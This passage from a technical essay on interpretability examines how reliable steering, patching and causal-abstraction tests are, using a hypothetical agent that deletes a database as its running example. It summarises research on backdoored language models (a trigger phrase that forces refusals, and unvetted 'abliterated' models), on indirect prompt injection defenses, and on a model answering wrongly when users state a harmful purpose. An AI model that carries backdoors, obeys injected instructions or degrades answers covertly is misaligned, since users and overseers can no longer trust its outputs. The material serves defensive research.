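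The database agent might follow the rule "delete when urgent" or the rule "delete when urgent and the live database is open". Suppose the second is correct, half of the prompts mention a deadline, and half of the prompts with a deadline and half of those without one use the live database. Removing urgency stops every deletion, as both rules predict. The researcher then copies the urgency value from one randomly chosen prompt into another. The first rule wrongly predicts a deletion when the copied value is high and the receiving prompt uses a test copy. This happens a quarter of the time, so the first rule scores 75% and the correct rule scores 100%.

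Geiger and colleagues show that causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, ablation and steering fit within this framework. Their theory leaves out probability, so anyone investigating an agent with random outputs would have to compare rates or hold the randomness fixed. Another limit, noted in Stanford's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, is that researchers have to choose which hypotheses to test and may miss the real causal structure if they choose badly.

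### Wrong answers to users who state a harmful purpose

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) described preliminary work on harmful requests in which one feature had a large effect, although much of the computation remained unexplained. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in the experiment. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1% (62 correct answers).

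A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the correct one in 93% of cases, which doesn't fit the explanation that the harmful statement changed which answer the model treated as true. However, the attention heads that normally pick out the correct answer were now often reading from the wrong one. This is evidence against a second explanation, that the model selected the correct answer as usual and a late layer reversed the choice.

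An attention head sets how much it reads from each earlier token by comparing a *query* vector at the current token with a *key* vector at the earlier one. The researchers found a "refuse and redirect" feature on the query side, which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. This feature combined with harm-detection features on the key side to reduce attention to the correct answer. Its interaction with the harm-detection features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features, but its interaction with the correct-answer features was negligible.

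Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93% (120 correct answers). Altering only the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect. Wrong answers fell from 67 to 9, so by the bounds given earlier, the probability of necessity is at least 58/67, or about 0.87, for the steering as a whole. This drop is strong evidence that the feature contributes to most of the errors on these questions, and the query intervention supports the proposed route through attention. Neither result shows that the model was deliberately choosing wrong answers. Its accuracy before steering was about what guessing would give, which fits the finding that the two answers received similar attention.

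The evidence on harm detection is less clear. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer did not reliably restore accuracy. Strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to steer at earlier layers and at more of them. They suggest that harm detection may be spread over several features. They also found that the error components interact with the refuse-and-redirect feature in ways they haven't fully characterized, so the remainder may contain part of the mechanism.

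Anthropic did not report switching on the refuse-and-redirect feature for questions without a harmful statement, so the study doesn't establish that the feature is sufficient. The base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement. The later training must have caused the difference, but it could have either created the mechanism or put an existing one to a new use.

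### Is partial understanding enough?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, argues that partial understanding is often enough. The interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, partly because the errors of learned dictionaries persisted and self-repair made interventions hard to interpret. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found that it couldn't tell how useful a lower reconstruction error was. It now wants researchers to judge their work by success on concrete tasks, which can include predicting the result of an intervention. In one of the paper's examples, a steering experiment at Anthropic exposed misaligned behavior that standard tests had missed, although the researchers' understanding of the model was very incomplete.

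Others share at least part of this view. In a 2025 review published on Neuronpedia, several research groups judged existing tools imperfect but good enough to answer many important questions. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in an interview with Robert Wiblin that he no longer sees a path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that choosing projects by expected impact steers researchers away from open-ended science, whose largest discoveries nobody could have planned. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that when work is judged by task performance, it continues because it improves a metric, whether or not it produces understanding.

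Google DeepMind's standard can also count against interpretability tools. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This is evidence against relying on partial readings of a model's internals, but not against removal tests, which measure an effect directly.

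How much of the computation needs explaining depends on the claim. A developer who wants to reduce deletions on the agent's current tasks can rely on a large, repeated drop in the deletion rate, even if most of the computation is unexplained. To claim that the agent will remain safe on different tasks, the developer needs to know which conditions in the unexplained part the result depends on, or test the agent on those tasks directly. Anthropic found interactions similar to those in the multiple-choice study when users listed medical symptoms or asked for a fake invoice. Researchers would need another experiment to test whether suppressing the same feature changes the model's answers in those cases.

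## Distribution shift: unnatural activations and unfamiliar prompts

In machine learning, *distribution shift* is a mismatch between the conditions in which researchers tested something and the conditions to which they apply the result. It can affect tests of mechanisms in two unrelated ways. First, an intervention may create activations that the model never produces by itself, most obviously when it sets a feature to ten times its usual value. The model may then respond through a pathway it doesn't normally use. Second, the activations may be normal while the test prompts differ from the episode in which the harm occurred. The result is then correct for those prompts but possibly wrong for the episode. Better replacement values can fix unnatural activations but not a poor choice of prompts.

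### Normal values in abnormal combinations

Suppose the database agent has one feature for urgency and another for double-checking its work. In real runs, one is high when the other is low, so the pair is usually (8, 2) or (2, 8). A researcher takes a run with (2, 8) and sets urgency to 8. Each value is within its normal range, but the pair (8, 8) never occurs in a real run, and the later layers were not trained to handle it.

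Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that if researchers swap single coordinates between natural activations often enough, some results will fall outside the natural set, unless that set is a box with sides parallel to the coordinates. They also examined three common methods, which were adding a difference between averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping values along directions found by training. With each method, the altered activations differed more from natural activations than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

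Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector to a natural activation almost surely produces an activation that no prompt produces exactly. A model accepts only a finite number of different prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points, and a steered activation almost surely falls between them. In three small models, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations worked on natural activations but failed at the first token on steered ones.

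However, even a tiny steering change would produce an activation that matches no natural one, so the theorem alone doesn't show that steered activations are unusual enough to matter. That depends on how far they are from natural activations and on how later layers process the difference. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of distance for later work.

### A dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used a very small network to show how an unnatural activation can produce a convincing result. The network takes a number x, computes the activation (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output equals x. The first coordinate has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output.

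We now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, but only along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third coordinate. The two activations, (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to (1, 0, 1).

| Activation | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, unaltered | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5, unaltered | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1, third coordinate patched from input 5 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
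| Input 1, patched along v from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along v changes the output exactly as patching the third coordinate does. But the patch takes the difference between the two inputs from a coordinate that no later computation uses, and it changes the output through a coordinate that is 0 in every ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small when the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. In this task, some attention heads send the name movers a signal about which name's position to avoid. The researchers searched the layer 8 MLP for this signal using *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. Patching along the resulting direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. But patching the MLP's whole activation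 slightly increased that preference, which suggests that the MLP doesn't normally carry the signal.

Removing the part of the direction that no later component can read reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

### Is it an illusion?

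Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They regarded such cases as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons, and argued that the check can also reject genuine mechanisms. In the small network, any change that doesn't affect the output counts as unread, including (0, −1, 2). The third coordinate lies partly along that vector, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the remaining vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5.

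The one-fifth figure holds only if the vector is left at its reduced length. Makelov's team rescaled such vectors to length 1, and patching along the rescaled vector gives the full 5. But rescaling also gives 5 for the dormant direction v, because only one direction can affect a network's output when it has a single output. Without rescaling, v keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine route only 20%. The check therefore can't distinguish v from the genuine route in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues on that point. It can still be informative in GPT-2, where an MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

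They also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak because patching the MLP directions changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov's team had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three components with an effect of nearly 50% each would reliably change the answer.

Whichever word one uses, an investigator needs to know whether the pathway was active in the original run. Patching the third coordinate also creates an activation the network never produces naturally, (1, 0, 5). But this activation is unusual only because its third coordinate doesn't match its first. No later computation uses that mismatch, and the output changes through the usual route. Grant and colleagues call such departures harmless, and call a departure pernicious if it activates a pathway that is inactive in natural runs, as patching along v does.

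An intervention of natural size can also be pernicious. In one of their examples, an activation has four numbers (a, b, c, d), and a later unit computes a + b − c − d, or 0 if that is negative. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit is 0 for all four. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit is now 0.5, and this alone makes the network answer A. Moving the altered activation to a weighted average of natural class A activations returns the unit to 0, and the network no longer answers A.

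A test can also miss these consequences. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention gave the intended answer in some contexts, but in others it gave a third answer that the network would not have given there without the intervention.

### Mappings that fit any explanation

Causal abstraction, which matches the variables of a simple explanation to parts of a network, has a related problem. A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers learn a mapping that rearranges the activations, swap a value in the rearranged version, and convert the result back. Most allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, although the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

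Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a suitable mapping then exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task. Each prompt has a distinct activation, so a flexible enough mapping can act as a lookup table. It identifies the two prompts in a swap and supplies an activation that produces the algorithm's answer. The explanation then passes because of the mapping, regardless of what the network computes.

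In experiments on the two-name task, nonlinear mappings reached 100% agreement with an algorithm on prompts not used to train the mappings, even when the language models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear mappings came close to full agreement only after the model was fully trained. An investigator who uses a flexible mapping should therefore fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the model. If it succeeds there too, its success on the trained model is little evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

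Requiring linear mappings prevents this, but it helps only if models store the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable nonlinearly, but Sutter and colleagues point to growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear mappings can also connect things that the model keeps separate. They combined a direction that separates prompts by one property with a direction that steers an unrelated output. In Pythia 1B, this made the model's preference for a singular or plural verb depend on the gender of the sentence's subject, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't otherwise follow one.

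Sutter and colleagues' other main case is more plausible as a real mechanism. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might store whether to carry a one. The researchers found a variable that appeared to do this, because swapping its value between two problems changed the tens digit as a carry would. Yet accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8% when they removed the two-dimensional space that contained the variable. Removing random spaces of the same size also had almost no effect. The variable could control the answer, but the model apparently didn't need it for addition, although the researchers note that backup mechanisms may have hidden some of the damage.

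This failure is harder to detect than a dormant pathway. The steering direction may be active on other prompts, so the altered activation can resemble one that the model produces naturally on different inputs. Measuring its distance from natural activations might therefore not reveal the problem. The removal test did indicate a problem, which is a strong reason not to rely on sufficiency tests alone.

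### One vector, four tasks

Many steering experiments assume that a direction stands for one concept, that more of the direction means more of the concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports counterexamples in common language models to the last two assumptions.

Hewitt trained a single vector to steer a model toward four different tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. When added at each of four strengths, the vector steered the model toward a different one of these tasks and not the other three. Hewitt also trained two vectors that steered toward different tasks, but whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

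Given this result, a researcher who adds a vector at one strength and sees a behavior can conclude only that the vector produces the behavior at that strength. The vector may not represent the behavior, and half as much of it may not produce a weaker version. Readings from an alarm that measures how far activations lie along the vector would have no fixed meaning, because a higher reading might indicate a different task.

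One objection is that Hewitt built these vectors to have this property, whereas researchers usually take averages over natural activations or use autoencoder features. Hewitt sees no reason to regard averages or autoencoder features as more natural, and asks anyone who does to give a definition of "natural" that excludes the counterexamples. Trained vectors also tend to steer better. But the experiments only show that such vectors exist. They don't measure how common they are among directions found in other ways, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly.

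An incident investigator can avoid this dispute by copying the activation's value from just before the harm, because the result then doesn't depend on what the direction would do at other strengths. The parasite features show that this isn't enough by itself.

Evidence from more ordinary steering vectors also counts against inferring that a vector encodes a concept because steering with it works. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. If a vector encodes a concept, a sparse autoencoder should decompose it into features that include the one for that concept. The right feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The autoencoder's dictionary or labels may explain part of this failure, so the result doesn't prove that the vectors work through a mechanism unrelated to the concept.

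### Keeping interventions close to normal

The simplest precaution is to stay within the range of doses found in real runs. A value copied from a real run is already in that range, but it still has to fit the surrounding activations. In the earlier example, the researcher could copy both urgency and double-checking from a run with a deadline, giving (8, 2) instead of (8, 8). This tests the two together, so it can no longer show that urgency alone is responsible.

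Researchers can also change the path they steer along. Natural activations often lie near a curved surface, so a straight line between two of them can leave it. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared a straight path with a curve fitted through natural activations. The straight path pushed the model's predictions far from the intended ones, while the curve kept them much closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) likewise replaces the activation with points along such a curve. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering on the assumption that larger doses take activations further from this surface and make the output less reliable.

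Researchers should compare an altered activation's distance from normal activations against a baseline. They can record activations from many natural runs and measure how far each one is from its nearest neighbor, then measure how far each altered activation is from its nearest natural one. If natural activations are typically 3 units from their nearest neighbor and the altered ones are 12 units away, the experiment needs smaller doses or better replacement values.

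In small artificial networks, Grant and colleagues found that this kind of distance predicted how badly a learned mapping would do on unfamiliar data, accounting for 73% of the variation. They also added a penalty for distance when training a mapping for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model. A moderate penalty brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without making the interventions less accurate.

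A short distance doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, so they also suggest checking for units that are inactive in every comparable natural run but become active after the intervention. This check would have exposed the problem in the four-number example.

### Do results transfer to other prompts?

Even an intervention that uses only natural activations is tested on particular prompts, and researchers noticed early that steering vectors could be unreliable on others. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined how steering vectors perform outside the setting where researchers found them. Joshi and colleagues cite it for cases where a probe read a concept accurately but steering along its direction didn't reliably change behavior. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) partly explains this unreliability. Steering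 worked better when the activations for the two kinds of example were further apart, and it was unreliable when no coherent direction represented the behavior.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports mixed results from applying vectors for writing traits to summaries and emails. Vectors for second-person narration and for using headers lost much of their effect, while a vector for a tweet-like style had a stronger effect. The vectors may therefore have captured aspects of each trait that are specific to the original task.

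*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found much better transfer. It studied whether models acknowledge, in their written reasoning, a cue planted in the prompt. Vectors from any of the datasets increased acknowledgment on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, even when they had no effect on the dataset they came from. The size of the effect depended mainly on which dataset the researchers tested a vector on. So a vector's success or failure on one set of prompts may not predict whether it will work on the incident's prompts.

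Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) provide the most systematic evidence for circuits in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

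One task gave the model a list of objects in boxes and asked what a certain box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 for faithfulness on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. The only difference a person would notice between the two sets of questions is the object's place in the list.

Pooling different prompts doesn't solve the problem. Rai and colleagues mixed the box task with addition and searched for one circuit in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit they found scored 0.70 on boxes and 0.92 on addition. The circuit for addition alone scored only −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored only 0.12 on addition. Most of the connections in the mixed circuit came from one or both of the separate circuits. An investigator who pooled a hundred varied incidents could find one circuit that accounts for all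 of them but is two mechanisms combined.

Some circuits transfer well. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a circuit for grammatical agreement had a sufficiency of 83% on its original sentence pattern and 81% to 88% on every altered pattern except one with an adverb after the object. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, transfer scores were between 0.81 and 0.99 when only the frequency of the words changed. The same study trained a model to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from memory, depending on a single token at the start. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between prompts that used the same method but not at all between prompts that used different methods, even when only that token differed. Similar wording therefore doesn't reliably show that two prompts use the same mechanism.

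### Why long episodes are harder

Most of these experiments used short prompts, often a single sentence, but an agent that deletes a database may have read and written many pages first. That earlier text can change what a direction represents.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. They made sure it still worked when a prompt told the model to answer every question with the opposite of the truth. Then they had the model process a long conversation about whether it was conscious. For questions about that topic, answers that started on the "true" side gradually moved to the "false" side, and vice versa. For general science questions, the separation between true and false answers stayed roughly the same.

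Replaying a script written by another model caused a similar reversal, while a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model may be taking on a role cued by the conversation. They also found that steering along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

In the database agent, an urgency direction found on one-paragraph prompts may therefore represent something else after fifty steps. Removing it could then fail for a reason unrelated to backups, and adding it could even have the opposite effect. An average over short prompts may also be an unnatural replacement value late in an episode, so the two kinds of distribution shift can occur together.

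Testing agents is also difficult because they read their own earlier output. If an investigator removes the feature throughout an episode, the agent may choose a different first command, receive a different result, and never reach the situation in which it deleted the records. A fall in deletions would therefore show that the feature affects the course of such episodes, but not that it affected the decision to delete.

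### New prompts and the original transcript

To support a general claim, researchers need to test on held-out prompts that they did not use to find the mechanism or choose the dose. These prompts should differ in kind from the ones they did use, for instance in task, length, language and position in an episode. New sentences from the same template aren't enough, as the perfect scores on untrained models show.

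*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures transfer as the share of a steering effect that remains when researchers replace English prompts with Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish ones. If they compared raw scores instead, they could mistake differences in the unsteered model's behavior across languages for a loss of transfer.

When baseline rates differ, it is fairer to compare the share of harmful actions a removal prevents than the drop in percentage points. Suppose removing urgency lowers the agent's deletion rate from 40% to 5% on the original prompts and from 20% to 13% on held-out ones. The removal prevents 87.5% of deletions on the original prompts and 35% on the held-out ones, so the mechanism still matters on the new prompts but no longer accounts for most of the harm. Comparing the drops of 35 and 7 percentage points would understate its role on the held-out prompts, because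 a rate of 20% cannot fall by 35 points.

A claim about one incident should be tested on the original transcript. The investigator keeps the text unchanged up to the step before the deletion, including every tool result, and has the agent continue many times with the mechanism intact and many times with it removed. To remove it, the investigator should substitute a value from a comparable point in another long episode. If the agent deletes the records in 12 of 20 continuations with urgency intact and 1 of 20 without it, urgency mattered at that step.

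The investigator can learn little about earlier steps from this test, because their results are already in the text. To examine those steps, the investigator has to restart from an earlier point and let the agent write new text, which makes the test less faithful to what happened. Tools may also return different results by then, and simulating them introduces other problems. If removing urgency prevents deletions on held-out prompts but makes no difference from any point in the original transcript, urgency is probably a common cause of deletions but was not needed for this one.

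## Off-target effects and the controls that expose them

Even on the original transcript and with natural activations, an intervention can change the harm rate without acting through the mechanism under test. Suppose removing the urgency feature lowers the database agent's deletions from 40 in 100 runs to 10. The investigator then counts the runs in which the agent sent any command to the database, and finds that these fell from 80 to 20. Half of them ended in a deletion before the removal, and half still do. The agent probably deletes less only because it uses the database less. (The comparison is rough, since the 20 runs that still reach the database may not be typical.)

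An *off-target effect* is any change an intervention causes other than the change to the mechanism under test. Interventions that push activations outside their normal range are more likely to have such effects, but interventions of natural size can have them too.

### Wrong reasons for a lower harm rate

A defense can reduce successful attacks by making an agent less capable overall. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) compared defenses against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read while doing its job. On capable models, the defenses that let through the fewest attacks either reduced the agent's performance on legitimate tasks by 22% to 89% or required fine-tuning the model. A ranking based only on successful attacks would have put the defenses that most damaged performance near the top.

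An intervention can also alter something that several behaviors share. In an artificial example, Hewitt trained a vector to steer toward four tasks at four strengths. A researcher who tested it on only one task would have missed the other three. Hewitt advises expecting a network to process any intervention in complicated ways and putting the effort into evaluating the results. In a more practical case, steering a model to stop refusing harmless requests can leave its general ability and its refusals of plainly harmful requests mostly intact, but make it easier to trick into helping with harmful ones.

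An intervention can make a model's output incoherent. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, tried to undo harmful medical advice by copying activations from an earlier version of the same model. In Qwen3-4B, their measure of the difference between the two versions pointed to layer 15, but copying activations there produced several broken outputs, so they used layer 13 instead. If they had only counted harmful answers, the broken outputs would have looked like successes because they contained no usable advice.

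Finally, the model may go on misbehaving in a way that the grader doesn't recognize.

### A backdoor that changed its wording

A *backdoor* is a behavior trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The post *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* reproduces an earlier attempt to remove one. The post fine-tunes Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat so that the phrase "Current Year: 2024" makes them answer ordinary questions with "I am sorry. I can not help with that". The standard measure, attack success rate, is the share of answers that contain this exact text.

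The first method was to find the attention heads most involved in the backdoor and set them to zero. With 32 heads removed, Llama's attack success rate was still about 99% when the author counted every kind of refusal. A narrower count showed the rate falling from nearly 100% to between 65% and 70%, but it missed variants such as "We are sorry", which appeared in 58 of the 256 answers.

The second method subtracted a vector built from the same heads' average activations on triggered prompts. By the standard measure, it removed 95% of Llama's backdoor. That measure was lowest when the vector was applied at layer 20, where 69.5% of the answers were exactly "Sorry. I can not help with that." The author then counted good answers instead. Llama answered 65.6% of the questions well without the trigger. With the trigger present and the vector applied at layer 11, the best layer by this count, it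 answered 30.5% well, recovering only 46% of its normal performance. Layer 20 gave about a tenth as many good answers as layer 11. The standard measure was too narrow, so it overstated the method's success and favored the wrong part of the model.

Removing heads also made both models start refusing some harmless questions that contained no trigger, and removing only two heads made Qwen's answers worse. These heads may have other functions in the model, though setting them to zero may also have removed more than necessary. The author suggests trying average values instead of zeros next.

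A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the answers as good, strange, wrong or refused. To check it, the author labeled 280 answers by hand and disagreed with it on 24. A second look showed that the grader was wrong in 13 of these cases and the author in 11. Human readers also make mistakes, but they can notice a kind of answer that the grader's instructions didn't cover, as happened with "We are sorry".

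### Comparing the mechanism with other targets

Most of the useful controls repeat the experiment with one thing changed. The most common one replaces the suspected direction with a random direction of equal size, to check whether any disturbance of that strength would have the same effect. This check is needed because steering along random directions can make a model comply with more harmful requests.

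One random direction is too few for a control. If the suspected direction is no different from n random ones, it still has a 1 in n + 1 chance of producing the largest effect, so the test needs 19 random directions to bring that chance down to 5%.

Removal tests also need a control matched for size. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the activation's length (one divided by the square root of 4,096). Projecting it out changes almost nothing, while projecting out a direction that the model uses may remove much more. The real removal can then look special merely because it was larger. A fairer control subtracts a random vector as long as the component that the real removal took away.

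Random directions are a fairly weak control even when the sizes are matched. They seldom correspond to anything the model represents, and later layers may respond to them less than to meaningful directions. Researchers can therefore also remove an unrelated feature, such as one for formal language, to test whether disrupting any meaningful content would have stopped the deletions. The unrelated feature should be about as active on the test prompts as the suspected one, because removing an inactive feature does nothing. Tagliabue and colleagues used both controls in their study of the pain direction.

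Repeating the intervention at another layer tests whether the location matters. If the same edit works equally well everywhere, general damage becomes a more likely explanation. A neighboring layer makes a poor control, because the residual stream carries much of the same information from one layer to the next. A distant layer is better, but the comparison is fair only if the edit is about the same size at both layers.

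### Sixteen backdoored models

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported an attempt to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about models that strangers have modified. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, more than 9,000 models have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction behind refusals, and some have millions of downloads. All of them have different weights from the original models, so a user can't easily tell whether the person who removed the refusals also added a backdoor.

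The team built a steering direction from the same six questions Anthropic had earlier used to build a probe for detecting models with backdoors. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

Without the random directions as controls, the team might have attributed any success to the direction the probe uses. The result suggests that the backdoors don't depend on that direction, but Anthropic's probe could still work as a detector.

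A direction built from the trigger worked better than the probe direction. Steering could therefore affect these backdoors when the direction was a good one, which makes the probe direction's failure more informative. The trigger direction is of little use as a defense, because a user who suspects a backdoor doesn't know the trigger. It is also unclear how much it would explain, since steering against the trigger may just keep the model from recognizing the phrase and leave whatever produces the bad behavior in place for another trigger.

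Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. This is to be expected because a multiple-choice question often requires only one token, and the model only has to favor the right letter over three others. A written answer takes hundreds of tokens, and each becomes input for the next. Suppose steering gives each token a 1% chance of sending the text off course. A one-token answer stays on course 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer does so only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). A capability test can therefore rule out general damage only if the model has to do the kind of work it was doing when the harm occurred, which for the database agent means complete tasks with tools.

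### Placebo training

When fine-tuning produces a mechanism, researchers also need a control for the training itself. Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so some of the differences between a model before and after harmful training will be unrelated to the harm.

Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a placebo model as a control. They fine-tuned one copy of a small Qwen model (half a billion parameters) on incorrect medical advice that played down symptoms and discouraged timely care. They fine-tuned a second copy, the placebo, on correct medical advice with identical settings, so that the two copies differed only in the quality of the advice they had learned from.

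They then gave each model 93 prompts describing emergencies and used a keyword search to count how often it recommended urgent care. The original model did so 29.0% of the time. Training on incorrect advice lowered the rate by 8.6 to 29.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the placebo, the interval ran from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 18.3, so medical fine-tuning by itself doesn't explain the drop.

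The team looked for the cause inside the model by comparing the two versions layer by layer. The versions differed most at the third-to-last layer, so the team patched activations there while the models generated their answers.

| Model receiving the activations | Source and layer | Change in urgent-care rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on incorrect advice | Original model, third-to-last layer | +11.8 points |
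| Trained on incorrect advice | Original model, third layer | About −3 points (not significant) |
| Placebo | Original model, third-to-last layer | No significant rise |
| Original | Model trained on incorrect advice, third-to-last layer | −18.3 points |

The first row is a removal test, which takes out what the harmful training changed at that layer. The last row is a sufficiency test, which reproduced a drop about as large as the one the training caused. Together they are good evidence that this layer carries much of the change. But a layer is a large target, and all the effects of earlier layers pass through it, so the result is far from a single-mechanism explanation.

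The two controls are weaker than they look. By the team's own measure, fine-tuning had hardly altered the early layers, so copying the third layer from one version to the other changed very little. A random change at that layer, as large as the one the main patch made, would have been a harder test. The placebo had no drop for the patch to reverse. It does rule out the explanation that the original model's activations push any medical model toward recommending urgent care. But a significant rise in one model and a nonsignificant rise in another don't establish that the two rises differ. With 93 prompts the uncertainty is large, and the confidence interval for the 11.8-point rise goes down to 2.2 points.

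The apparent success of the patch also depends on how it is measured. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model judge rated the safety of the harmful model's answers at 1.97 before patching and 3.73 afterward, slightly above the original model's 3.57. By this measure the patch fully restored safety, but the keyword count showed only a partial recovery.

Researchers can use the same kind of control to measure side effects. For instance, *can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares a poisoned model's scores on ordinary benchmarks with those of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

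### The trade-off between success and coherence

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring both the effect of an intervention and the damage it does. *Intervention success rate* is how often strengthening a feature has the intended effect on the text, such as more mentions of Paris when the feature stands for references to Paris. *Coherence* covers grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. A language model scored coherence, and the team checked its scores against human ratings and a grammar checker.

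The researchers tested four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, on 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?". A model can answer these on almost any topic, so the steered text could satisfy both the prompt and the intervention. They describe this as an easy setting that gives a kind of upper bound. A strength of 2 means different things for different methods, so they compared methods by how far each moved the activations relative to the activations' size.

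Even in this setting, interventions often made the text less coherent, and asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better balance between mentioning the topic and staying coherent. For simple, concrete topics, methods that translate activations into scores for words in the model's vocabulary did better than sparse autoencoders and probes. The team thinks that probes pick up accidental correlations and that many autoencoder features are mislabeled. A weak result can therefore come from a badly chosen feature, and strengthening the intervention to compensate damages the text.

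Prompting is a useful comparison for a developer who wants to control a model, but researchers testing a mechanism can't use it in place of an intervention, because a prompt changes many parts of the model at once.

In a necessity test, the investigator can choose a control intervention that reduces coherence as much as the one being tested. Suppose removing urgency lowers deletions from 40 to 10 in 100 runs and the share of coherent runs from 98% to 80%. The investigator strengthens a random intervention until it also leaves 80% of runs coherent, then counts the deletions again. If there are 34, damage that lowers coherence accounts for about 6 of the 30 deletions that disappeared. If there are 12, it could account for nearly all of them. This assumes the two interventions damage the model in similar ways, so someone should still read the transcripts.

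Russinovich built such checks into the choice of direction. CounterSteer finds a direction from pairs of episodes that differ only in whether the agent follows a planted instruction, and keeps it only if it passes causal and capability tests fixed in advance. Fixing the tests in advance prevents researchers from trying many directions and layers and then adopting whatever standard the best one meets. Across five models, subtracting the direction from the text that tools returned lowered the success rate of new attacks from 21–100% to 0–17%. The agents kept 93–100% of their performance on legitimate tasks, after an adjustment for typography. They lost more performance on some tasks that required reasoning about the altered text, where one would expect this edit to have side effects.

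### Silencing part of a brain

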